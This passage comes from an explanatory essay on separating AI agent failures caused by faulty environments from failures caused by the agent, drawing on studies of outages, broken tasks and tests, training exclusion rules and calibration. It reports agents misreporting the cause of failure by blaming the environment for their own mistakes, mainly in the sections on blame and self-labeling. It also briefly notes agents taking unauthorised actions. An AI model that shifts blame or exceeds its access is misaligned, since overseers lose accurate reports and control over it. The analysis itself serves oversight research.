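| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% |

The outage explains why the first plan failed, but another way to reach the answer always existed, so much of the loss comes from the agents' failure to find it. In 53–66% of the failures with a disabled function, a function the agent needed never appeared in its search results. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, so that it didn't have to search, disabling one of them did little damage. An engineer could therefore restore the service or improve how the agent searches for an alternative, but labeling the failure only as an "external factor" would suggest just the first repair.

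These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Yu and colleagues tested two newer ones, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by adding distracting material that left every task solvable. Scores fell by an average of 6.3%, but one combination of method and model lost 45% on one set of tasks. Distracting material is a milder problem than a disabled function, so the smaller average loss doesn't show that newer models recover better from outages.

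An agent's ability to recover also makes it harder to divide a failure into skill and luck. Pan and Schölkopf's method counts any change in success probability caused by the environment's response as luck. Gemini 2.0's success rate falls by about 30 points when its first function is disabled, and the method would attribute that drop to luck. But success probability depends on the agent, and one that reliably found the alternative would lose almost nothing from the same fault. The method's estimate of Gemini 2.0's bad luck therefore includes the model's weakness at recovering.

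A trainer who removes every run with an outage also removes the agent's practice at recovering from outages. The trainer can instead disable the same function in every attempt in a group. Because every attempt then has the same fault, differences between their results mostly reflect how well the agent responded.

Sometimes the right response is to stop. When Wang and colleagues left the agents with only unsuitable functions, Llama 3.3 often gave up before its turns ran out, but Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. If the reward depends only on completing the task, both agents get the same score, even though Llama 3.3 more often responded correctly.

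### Tasks that no agent could complete

Impossible tasks can enter training by accident. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites, such as shops and banks, with 6,842 tasks for training web agents. They then searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task and found one for only 48.6% of the tasks.

One task was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. The shop's list showed a price of $24.99, but the product page showed $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without putting anything in the cart, and no button on the site could record an order, so every agent would fail the task, even with a correct strategy.

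Zhang and colleagues repaired the websites and then put defects back to see which ones did the most harm. For each type of defect, they trained the same small agent on the damaged websites and measured how far its success rate fell on websites it hadn't seen.

- Feasibility defects, such as a missing submit button, caused the largest drops.
- Structural defects, such as a broken link to a page the agent needs, also caused large drops.
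- Update defects, where the website wrongly rejects or records a change to its database, did serious harm even when the agent could reach every page.
- Content defects, such as placeholder text or a badly formatted date, were the most common, but many of them had little effect.

A related experiment shows the size of the effect. The researchers left out one check at a time, so the defects it would have caught stayed in the websites.

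| Checks used | Tasks that can be completed | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| All except consistency between pages | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| All except validation of database updates | 93.9% | 48.1% |
| All except feasibility | 75.6% | 38.5% |

Leaving out the feasibility check cost 20 percentage points, about twice as much as leaving out either of the others.

Feasibility defects do more harm than their frequency suggests because each one affects every attempt at its task. If an agent attempts ten tasks 100 times each, and nine of them contain a harmless typo while the tenth has no submit button, the missing button causes 100 false failures.

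The harm also depends on how the agent learns. If the reward depends only on the final result, a group-relative advantage is zero when every attempt in a group fails, so an impossible task would only waste computing time. Zhang and colleagues instead used PPO, which compares the reward with a prediction based on what the agent sees. An impossible task can look just like a possible one, so the prediction might be a 60% chance of success. Every attempt then falls short of it, and training penalises correct steps along with wrong ones.

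Update defects resemble the time limit that hurt strategy A. The reward deducts 0.2 points whenever the website rejects an update. An agent that fills in an order correctly and presses a faulty button therefore loses points it would have kept if it had never reached the button.

The agent in these experiments had fewer than 10 million parameters and chose among the buttons and fields on each page, so the drops could be quite different for a large language model. The repairs did help on WebShop, an existing set of shopping tasks outside the generated websites. The agent succeeded in 29.6% of WebShop tasks after training on the unrepaired websites. Training on repaired websites raised this to 37.2% when the agent was rewarded only for the final result, and to 43.8% when it was also rewarded for progress.

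### Faulty tests

Faulty tests are also external factors, and they can be common. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software issues that Shen and colleagues used, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole collection is probably lower, but the roughly 82 flawed problems it found are still about 16% of the 500 in the collection. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken.

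Such figures make a failed test weaker evidence that the agent was at fault, particularly on problems that many models fail. The models may fail because the problem is hard, or because its tests accept only one of several correct solutions.

The search that Zhang and colleagues used to find impossible tasks wouldn't catch an overly narrow test. For example, a test might call a function by a name that the task description never mentions. The reference solution uses that name and passes, so the task counts as possible. An agent that solves the same problem with a different name fails every time. Training on such tasks rewards guessing the habits of whoever wrote the test, and collecting more runs doesn't help. One way to find these tests is to try several correct solutions that different people wrote independently.

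The software around a test can also be at fault. In KAT-Coder's training, settings from the sandbox sometimes overrode those of the program that checked the agent's work, which made the checker give wrong verdicts. *ClawGym II* (2026), which describes training agents inside existing harnesses, reports that software reading the model's output as it was generated cut off correctly written tool calls in rare cases. The developers fixed this by making the software wait for the complete output.

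False rejections can produce large penalties when an agent has mastered a task. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if only one of n attempts succeeds, its group-relative advantage is √(n − 1). The same formula gives the size of the penalty if only one attempt fails. If eight attempts are all correct but a test wrongly rejects one, that attempt gets −√7, or about −2.65, and each of the others gets about +0.38. Later groups should even out a random rejection, but if the test always rejects that kind of solution, the agent will learn to avoid it.

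### Leaving faulty runs out of training

Several training teams discard runs spoiled by a fault. Pu and colleagues, who train an open-weight model to use simulated everyday apps, leave a run out of the update when they detect a fault in the software serving the model. *ClawGym II* does the same when the sandbox fails to start or returns a connection error.

Both also remove these runs before computing the group average. In the earlier group of eight attempts, four succeed, two fail because of an outage and two fail because of a bad plan. If the trainer leaves the outage attempts in the average and only skips their updates, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each remaining failure gets −1. These add up to +2, so training also rewards whatever the six remaining attempts have in common, including any shared bad habits. If the trainer removes the outage attempts first, the advantages add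 up to zero.

Runs that hit a time limit are harder to deal with. *ClawGym II* stops runs at a fixed time but lists only explicit sandbox failures among those it discards. Discarding timed-out runs as well can inflate a strategy's success rate. Suppose strategy A would succeed in 80 of 100 runs, but 30 time out and are discarded. If the timeouts are random, the remaining 70 runs should contain about 56 successes, which keeps the measured success rate near 80%. But runs often take a long time because the agent is stuck. If the 30 include all 20 runs that would have failed, the remaining 70 all succeed and the measured rate is 100%. The agent is then never penalized for getting stuck, and it can avoid a penalty by running until the time limit. A trainer should therefore discard a timed-out run only if something other than its length points to a fault, such as a record of a slow disk.

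*Orchard* (2026), a set of tools for training agents, retries failed operations. If a sandbox seems to have crashed because it ran out of memory or processing power, the retry gets more of both. This saves the run, but it can hide a wasteful strategy that would crash on an ordinary machine. *OpenThoughts-Agent* instead gives no reward to a run that exhausts its memory. Which rule is better depends on whether the agent will have the extra memory when deployed.

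Reports on agent training also use the word "masking" for hiding the text that tools return from the training objective, so the model doesn't learn to write tool output itself. Pu and colleagues and *Orchard* both do this. It doesn't protect an agent from faults, because the agent's own words still receive the reward or penalty for the whole run. If an outage ruins the run, masking the error message doesn't spare the correct action that came before it.

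There is some evidence that dealing with faults improves training, but it doesn't show how much the exclusion rules contribute. Pu and colleagues' score rose from about 47 to 73–74 after they stabilised their system. As with KAT-Coder's repairs, they compared results before and after, so other changes may have helped. A controlled test would train two copies of a model on the same system and discard faulty runs for only one.

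### Blaming the environment for the agent's mistake

Agents can also learn to blame their environment for their own errors. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues let agents work normally, then damaged the records of their runs before the agents learned from them. They deleted about a quarter of the agents' text and the tool output in short blocks, without marking the gaps, but left the results of the runs unchanged.

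When ACE was run on spreadsheet tasks with damaged records, 63% of the agent's reflections on its runs mentioned garbled or truncated output, compared with 7% when the records were intact. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 79% and 13%. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search. In one case, the agent blamed the garbled output for a failed task and wrote a rule about how far to trust its tools. The rule did not correct the original mistake.

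The agent was right that text was missing, but the researchers deleted it after the run had ended, so the deletion can't have caused the failure. A human investigator can make the same mistake by finding a gap in a log and assuming the tool was broken during the run.

Agents that learned from damaged records also improved only about a third as much as agents that learned from intact ones, averaged over three learning methods, two models and six sets of tasks.

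In another experiment, the researchers sometimes gave the agent the result of a different run. One agent completed its task but received another run's failing score, so it invented a reason for the failure and changed two of its rules. The agents thus blamed themselves even when they had succeeded, although they blamed the environment when they had failed.

Automatic labels can be too generous to the agent as well. Zhang and colleagues sort failures in a fixed order, starting with causes outside the agent:

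1. If no sequence of actions could have completed the task, the environment gets the blame.
2. If the website rejected an update or its database became inconsistent, the update gets the blame.
3. If the agent made more than 80% of the measured progress but still failed, the reward gets the blame.
4. The agent gets the blame for any other failure.

The procedure's first step excuses an agent that chooses the wrong product in a shop with a broken checkout, even though the agent would have failed in a working shop too. The website may also reject an update because the agent submitted something invalid. And an agent that completes nearly the whole task but forgets the last step can end up in the third group. The procedure probably overstates how many failures the environment caused, but searching for a possible solution is still a good first check.

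Hard tasks can look broken too. If an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time, the probability that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%. A trainer who discards tasks after eight straight failures will lose about two thirds of the tasks at this level. With 32 attempts, the share lost falls to 19%. Pu and colleagues point out that earlier projects dropped the hardest tasks as harmful. Pu's team instead kept these tasks, made more attempts at each, and found that they were the last ones the agent could still learn from.

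In 2026, developers attributed some of their agents' unauthorised actions to misconfigured tests. But a misconfigured test can explain how an agent gained access to a system without excusing what the agent did there.

### Which mistake costs more

For strategies A and B, the cost of each mistake depends on whether the time limit also applies in use. If it doesn't, a trainer who penalises A's timeouts ends up with an agent that follows B and succeeds in 60% of runs instead of 80%. If it does, a trainer who excuses them ends up with an agent that follows A and succeeds in 56% instead of 60%. Let q be the probability that the limit applies in use. The expected losses, in percentage points, are

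penalising: 20(1 − q)

excusing: 4q

Excusing the timeouts is better if q is below 20/24, or about 83%. If the limit cut off 60% of A's runs, A would succeed only 32% of the time and the loss from excusing them would be 28q. The trainer should then excuse the timeouts only if q is below 20/48, or about 42%. So a trainer who doesn't know whether a fault will occur in use should usually excuse a moderate one but be much more careful with a severe one.

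The balance changes when the agent's own decision may have caused serious harm. With the earlier gain of 1 and loss of 9, an agent that wrongly learns to avoid deletions that are 95% safe gives up an average of 0.5 per directory. If the deletions are only 80% safe and an investigator wrongly blames an outage, the agent keeps making them and loses an average of 1.0 per directory. Backing up each directory before deleting it limits that loss, whatever the cause.

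## What a confident failure says about the agent's confidence

A single confident failure is weak evidence that an agent was overconfident, even when no outage explains the failure. A calibrated agent still fails in one out of ten runs where it states 90% confidence.

### Updating on one failure

Suppose an agent always states 90% confidence on a certain kind of task. An investigator thinks it equally likely that its true success rate, when nothing external goes wrong, is 0.9 or 0.6. The agent then fails once. A failure has a probability of 0.1 if the rate is 0.9 and 0.4 if the rate is 0.6, so by Bayes' rule

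Pr(rate is 0.6 | failure) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.80

The failure makes overconfidence more likely, but there is still one chance in five that the agent was calibrated.

Now suppose that external faults ruin 10% of all runs and leave no trace. The probability of a failure is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 at the higher success rate and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 at the lower one. The same failure now raises the probability of the lower rate from 0.50 to only 0.46/0.65 = 0.71. If the investigator knows that an outage unrelated to the agent's skill caused the failure, the probability stays at 0.50.

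Even ten runs may not settle the question. If there are no external faults, the probability that the agent's true success rate is 0.6 falls to 0.38 after two failures in ten runs, but rises to 0.79 after three and 0.96 after four. An investigator who ignores external faults can reach the wrong answer no matter how many runs there are. If the true rate is 0.9 but faults ruin more than about 14% of runs, the agent succeeds in less than 77% of them, which fits a rate of 0.6 better than 0.9.

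The even starting odds were an assumption. If most agents are overconfident, the investigator should start with higher odds of overconfidence. If the lower rate starts with a probability of 0.8, one failure without external faults raises that probability to 0.94.

### How overconfident agents are

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Three models attempted the tasks, and separate agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success at different times. An agent estimating before the attempt could read the code but not run it, while one estimating afterwards reviewed the finished solution.

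| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate after | Estimate after, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Faulty tests may explain some of the gap, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If the tests for 30 of these 100 tasks rejected every solution, the models' success rates on the other 70 would be 50%, 31% and 39%. All three models would still have been overconfident by 22 to 46 points after the attempt.

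Seeing the finished solution didn't help the models tell good attempts from bad ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the attempt and between 0.51 and 0.58 afterwards. It fell for all three models, though the differences are too small to be statistically significant with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer and distracts it from how hard the task is.

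Confidence usually fell during the attempt, but for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 it fell about as much in successes as in failures. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs brought the estimates closer to the truth. In one case, a one-line change that added a missing field to a library website's search failed its tests. The ordinary reviewer had given the change an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would drop the field again, and gave the change a 25% chance.

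With the instruction, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for correct and incorrect solutions, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked as well. The other two models lowered theirs more for incorrect solutions, which suggests that they found real problems, although neither difference was statistically significant. Newer models may be better calibrated than these.

### Whether failing teaches an agent to expect failure

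*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether an overconfident agent corrects itself after a few failures. The researchers offered models a series of nine programming contracts, chosen so that each model could complete half of them. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. After every accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and the whole history stayed in its prompt.

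All the models remained overconfident. By the ninth contract, their average estimates of success were still above 50%, although they had been failing half the time. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed, it went on accepting nearly as many contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little but cut the share of contracts it accepted to about half, and its profits rose. As it became more cautious, it started using some ability it already had to tell which tasks it could do, but that ability hadn't improved.

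The models' choices were roughly consistent with their own estimates and some aversion to risk. So when they accepted bad contracts, the main fault was in their estimates rather than their threshold for acting. This distinction matters when deciding what to change after a failure labeled "underestimated risk". Claude Sonnet 3.5 partly made up for its high estimates by being cautious, which worked in this game but could make it refuse good tasks elsewhere.

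Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for an estimate after every step of 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, while the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected during runs usually fell. The two studies used different tasks, models and prompts, and Kaddour and colleagues' prompt told the estimating agent to look for signs of confusion. An agent's confidence during a run therefore depends partly on how someone asks for it.

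The contract experiment used models from 2025 and earlier, with their hidden reasoning switched off so that they couldn't solve a task before estimating. Models that reason first may learn more from failure. But outside an experiment, agents seldom get such quick and reliable feedback.

### Confidence in a plan that can't work

Agents can also fail without making any visible mistake. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that carry out every action correctly but follow a plan that can't reach the goal. For example, an agent may search a source that doesn't contain the answer. Each search returns a valid result, so nothing in the record looks like an error and the agent keeps searching.

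In the disk-space example, an agent that checks only which programs are running will miss the report program, which runs at night. The check returns an accurate list, so the agent becomes more confident that nothing uses the directory.

A failure like this could fall under three of the four causes. If the agent would have chosen another check after learning that some programs run only at night, it lacked context. If it knew that but put the chance of missing a program at 2% when it was 30%, it underestimated the risk. If it knew that, estimated the risk correctly and still chose the same check, the plan was flawed.

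Wang and colleagues don't separate these cases. They call an agent miscalibrated when its belief about whether a plan is feasible differs from what complete information would show. This definition is stricter than ordinary calibration. An agent that correctly gives a plan a 90% chance on the available evidence would count as miscalibrated in the one case out of ten where the plan turns out to be impossible.

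The proposed remedy, EPC-AW, uses three agents that each keep a different part of the run in memory. One of them, the planner, proposes several plans. Each agent scores the plans and predicts how the others would score them. The system uses these scores to pick a plan, and when its pick differs from the planner's top-scoring plan, it writes a rule that the planner must follow from then on. Average accuracy over six sets of questions rose from 36.5% to 46.3%. The best alternative tested, which was to return to an earlier step and plan again, reached 41.6%.

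It is less clear why EPC-AW works. Wang and colleagues say it favours plans whose scores are stable across agents, but their formula rewards plans that agents rate higher than they expect others to. If every agent gives a plan 5 and expects the others to give it 5, the plan gets log(5/5) = 0. If every agent gives a plan 3 and expects the others to give it 2, the plan gets log(3/2) = 0.41 and ranks higher. Without the accumulated rules, choosing plans this way made little difference on two of the four question sets tested and lowered accuracy on the other two, so the rules seem essential. The study also didn't measure whether the planner's confidence became more accurate, so the better results could come from better plans alone.

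### Reflection that makes an agent surer of a mistake

An obvious remedy for overconfidence is to make the agent think again before it acts. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step and explain any doubts. If confidence was below a threshold, the agent had to address those doubts and propose three new actions. The system chose among them based on the agent's confidence and how often it proposed the same action.

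In ALFWorld, the text-based household game, the share of tasks solved rose from 63.6% to 74.3%. Reflection and the record of past doubts together turned failures into successes in 14.3% of runs and successes into failures in 3.6%. (The paper calls these shares of the failures and of the successes, but they match the overall results only as shares of all runs.)

Reflection often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because successful runs tended to start with high confidence, which left little room for it to rise. But in some failures, the agent talked itself into a plan based on something it had made up, a pattern called "Delusional Confirmation". Choosing the action that the agent proposes most confidently and most often doesn't prevent this, because an agent can repeat the same mistake three times.

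A calibrated agent can't expect its confidence in an action to rise, on average, just from reviewing it. Suppose it gives an action a 70% chance of being right, then runs a check that shows for certain whether it is. Its confidence should rise to 100% in 70% of cases and fall to 0% in the other 30%, so the average stays at 70%. If an agent nearly always becomes more confident after reviewing the same action, its confidence was either too low before the review or too high after it. The agents in this study could also switch to a better action, which would justify higher confidence, so the increase alone doesn't prove that they were miscalibrated.

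Reflection helps with missing context only if it makes the agent look something up. If the agent rereads what it already has, it may find a flaw in its plan, but it may also dismiss a reasonable doubt and underestimate the risk. An agent that first gives deleting "export_cache" a 70% chance of being safe would fall below the 90% threshold and stop. If reflection raises that estimate to 95% without new evidence, the agent deletes the directory. An investigator should therefore check what the agent learned between the two estimates.

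### What confidence should predict

So far, "success" has meant that the whole run succeeded, but people disagree about whether an agent's confidence should predict that. If an agent's strategy works 90% of the time and outages ruin 10% of runs, the agent will succeed in 81% of runs. It should state 81% if it is predicting whether the run will succeed, and 90% if it is predicting whether its decision is sound. An outage shouldn't count against the 90% estimate, but scoring that estimate by whether runs succeed would make the agent look overconfident by nine points.

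Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that an agent's confidence should predict whether its attempt will eventually succeed. Whoever supervises the agent has to decide whether to let it continue, ask it to check something, or hand the task to a person, and that decision depends on whether the attempt will succeed. Hathidara also points out that long tasks have many valid solutions, so it is often unclear whether a single step is correct. GRPO already produces several attempts at each task with known results, so no extra labeling is needed.

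The training method rewards each step's stated confidence c with

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt later succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent earns most by stating its true chances. If the chance of success is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.75.

Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in ALFWorld with four versions of the reward. The average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before. Most of this improvement came from learning to expect failure. Failed attempts are longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and an agent that stated 5.7% every time would have had almost no gap.

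Training also made the agent somewhat better at telling successes from failures. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the steps where the agent was most confident, 56–66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training. But the agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. When it attempted the same task several times, it was no better than before at telling which attempt would succeed. In a second game, TextWorld, it did get better at this in the early steps of an attempt, but the improvement disappeared when all steps were counted.

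An investigator can't learn much about the cause of a failure from such an estimate. A low number at the first step means the agent often fails at tasks like this one. It doesn't show that the agent noticed a bad decision. The study didn't add outages to the games, so it doesn't test the case where the two kinds of confidence differ.

The method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* by Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) also predicts only whether a run succeeded, although the paper lists tool failures and unreliable data as sources of uncertainty separate from what the model knows. The method uses patterns in the probabilities that the model gave to its own words throughout the run. On one very hard set of questions, the average gap between confidence and actual success rate was 0.66 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.03 for this method.

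Hathidara's first reason is convincing for supervision, because an operator who needs a report tonight doesn't care why the agent might fail to produce it. The second is weaker, because a trainer can define a sound decision as one that usually succeeds when the environment works, without picking out one correct action. To measure that, the trainer needs only outcomes and a way to recognise the runs that external faults ruined. But recognising those runs depends on attribution, which can be wrong, and a method based only on results avoids that dependence.

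### Two records

An agent, or the operator who keeps its statistics, doesn't have to choose. It can record how often the strategy succeeds when nothing external interferes, s, and how often the environment ruins a run, f. The chance of eventual success is then

s × (1 − f)

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has made 50 attempts to delete an unused directory. Outages stopped ten before the agent deleted anything, with almost no loss. Of the other 40, 38 succeeded and two deleted something important. As before, a success gains 1 and a wrong deletion loses 9.

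| | One record | Two records |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | 38 successes in 50 attempts | 38 successes in 40 attempts without an outage, and 10 outages in 50 |
| Chance of success next time | 76% | 95% × 80% = 76% |
| Expected value of trying | 0.76 − 0.24 × 9 = −1.40 | 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 9) = 0.40 |
| Chance of success once outages fall to 2% | Still 76%, until new results come in | 95% × 98% = 93% |

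Both methods predict the same success rate but lead to opposite decisions. With one record, the agent treats every outage as if it had destroyed something and stops deleting directories that are worth deleting. With two records, it keeps deleting them and adjusts as soon as an engineer repairs the service.

If nobody knows why a run failed, the operator can split the failure between the environment's record and the strategy's. In the first example, with even odds between the two rates and faults in 10% of runs, the average chance of a failure is 0.325, so the chance that a fault was responsible is 0.1/0.325, or 31%. The operator could add 0.31 of a failure to the environment's record and 0.69 to the strategy's, then revise the split if a log is found.

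The formula works only if faults are equally likely for every strategy. If a time limit mostly stops careful strategies, the formula needs a separate fault rate for each strategy. An agent's own mistakes can also be recorded as external faults. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues distinguish randomness in the environment from the agent's ignorance, but note that an early error becomes part of the history and constrains later steps as if it came from outside. For example, if an agent writes a wrong path into a settings file on Monday and a program can't find its data on Tuesday, the failure looks external even though the agent caused it.

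### When agents label their own failures

Separate records give the agent an incentive to blame the environment if the agent decides which failures were external. Suppose it succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and attributes half of its 40 failures to the environment. Its record will then show 60 successes in 80 runs, or 75%. If it attributes all 40 to the environment, its record will show 100%. Training that leaves out external failures would reward the same behaviour, because the agent would avoid a penalty for each failure it blamed on the environment.

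Models tend to make such excuses even without a reward. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 records of failures that could be the fault of either the agent or something outside it. The agent worked for a person in half of the records and carried out another agent's plan in the rest. Each model read every record twice, once told to reflect on its own work and once as an outside auditor, and had to choose between an internal and an external cause. The table shows how often it chose the external cause.

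| Model | Working for a person: own work | Working for a person: auditor | Working with an agent: own work | Working with an agent: auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 6% | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 4% | 63% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 4% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 20% | 65% | 39% |
| QwQ-32B | 23% | 8% | 68% | 47% |

All six models blamed external causes more often when they thought the work was their own. But when the other party was a person, the more capable models rarely blamed that person, whether or not they thought the work was their own. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent under both conditions in 94% of those cases. An operator who relied on its labels would probably blame the agent for many failures caused by unclear instructions.

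These results show that a model's role changes its answer, but they don't show which answer is right, because the failures were designed to be ambiguous. The models also hadn't done the work and were only told to treat it as their own.

Other evidence on whether models favour their own work is mixed. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate incorrect code as more likely to be correct when it appears as their own earlier output. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Both models may have rated GPT's solutions higher because they were better. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of players shared a risk and then divided the credit or blame. The agents favoured themselves less than human players did,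 but they chose the middle of the scale in 74% of rounds, which makes any bias hard to detect.

Training can make a model's attributions more consistent. Li and colleagues used tasks in which the cause could be checked. A failure was external if the documents an agent received lacked the evidence it needed, and internal if the evidence was there but the answer was wrong. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write a first explanation, argue against it, and then reach a conclusion that fits the evidence. On financial questions, it identified the cause correctly 71% of the time, compared with 55% for the best of three larger models that the researchers only prompted. In 5% of cases, it made an excuse that it dropped when acting as an auditor, while the larger models did so in 14–25%. On database questions, it did so in 10% of cases, no better than the best larger model. The larger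 models had no training on these labels, so the comparison favours the trained one.

It is safer to let the agent suggest a cause but require evidence from outside its own account before anyone records a failure as external. The evidence should date from the run, because agents have blamed their tools after researchers damaged only the records. An operator can also check the agent's explanations without reading any runs, by comparing totals. If an agent blames outages for 20 of its 100 runs, but outages affected only three according to the service's log, at least 17 of those explanations are wrong.
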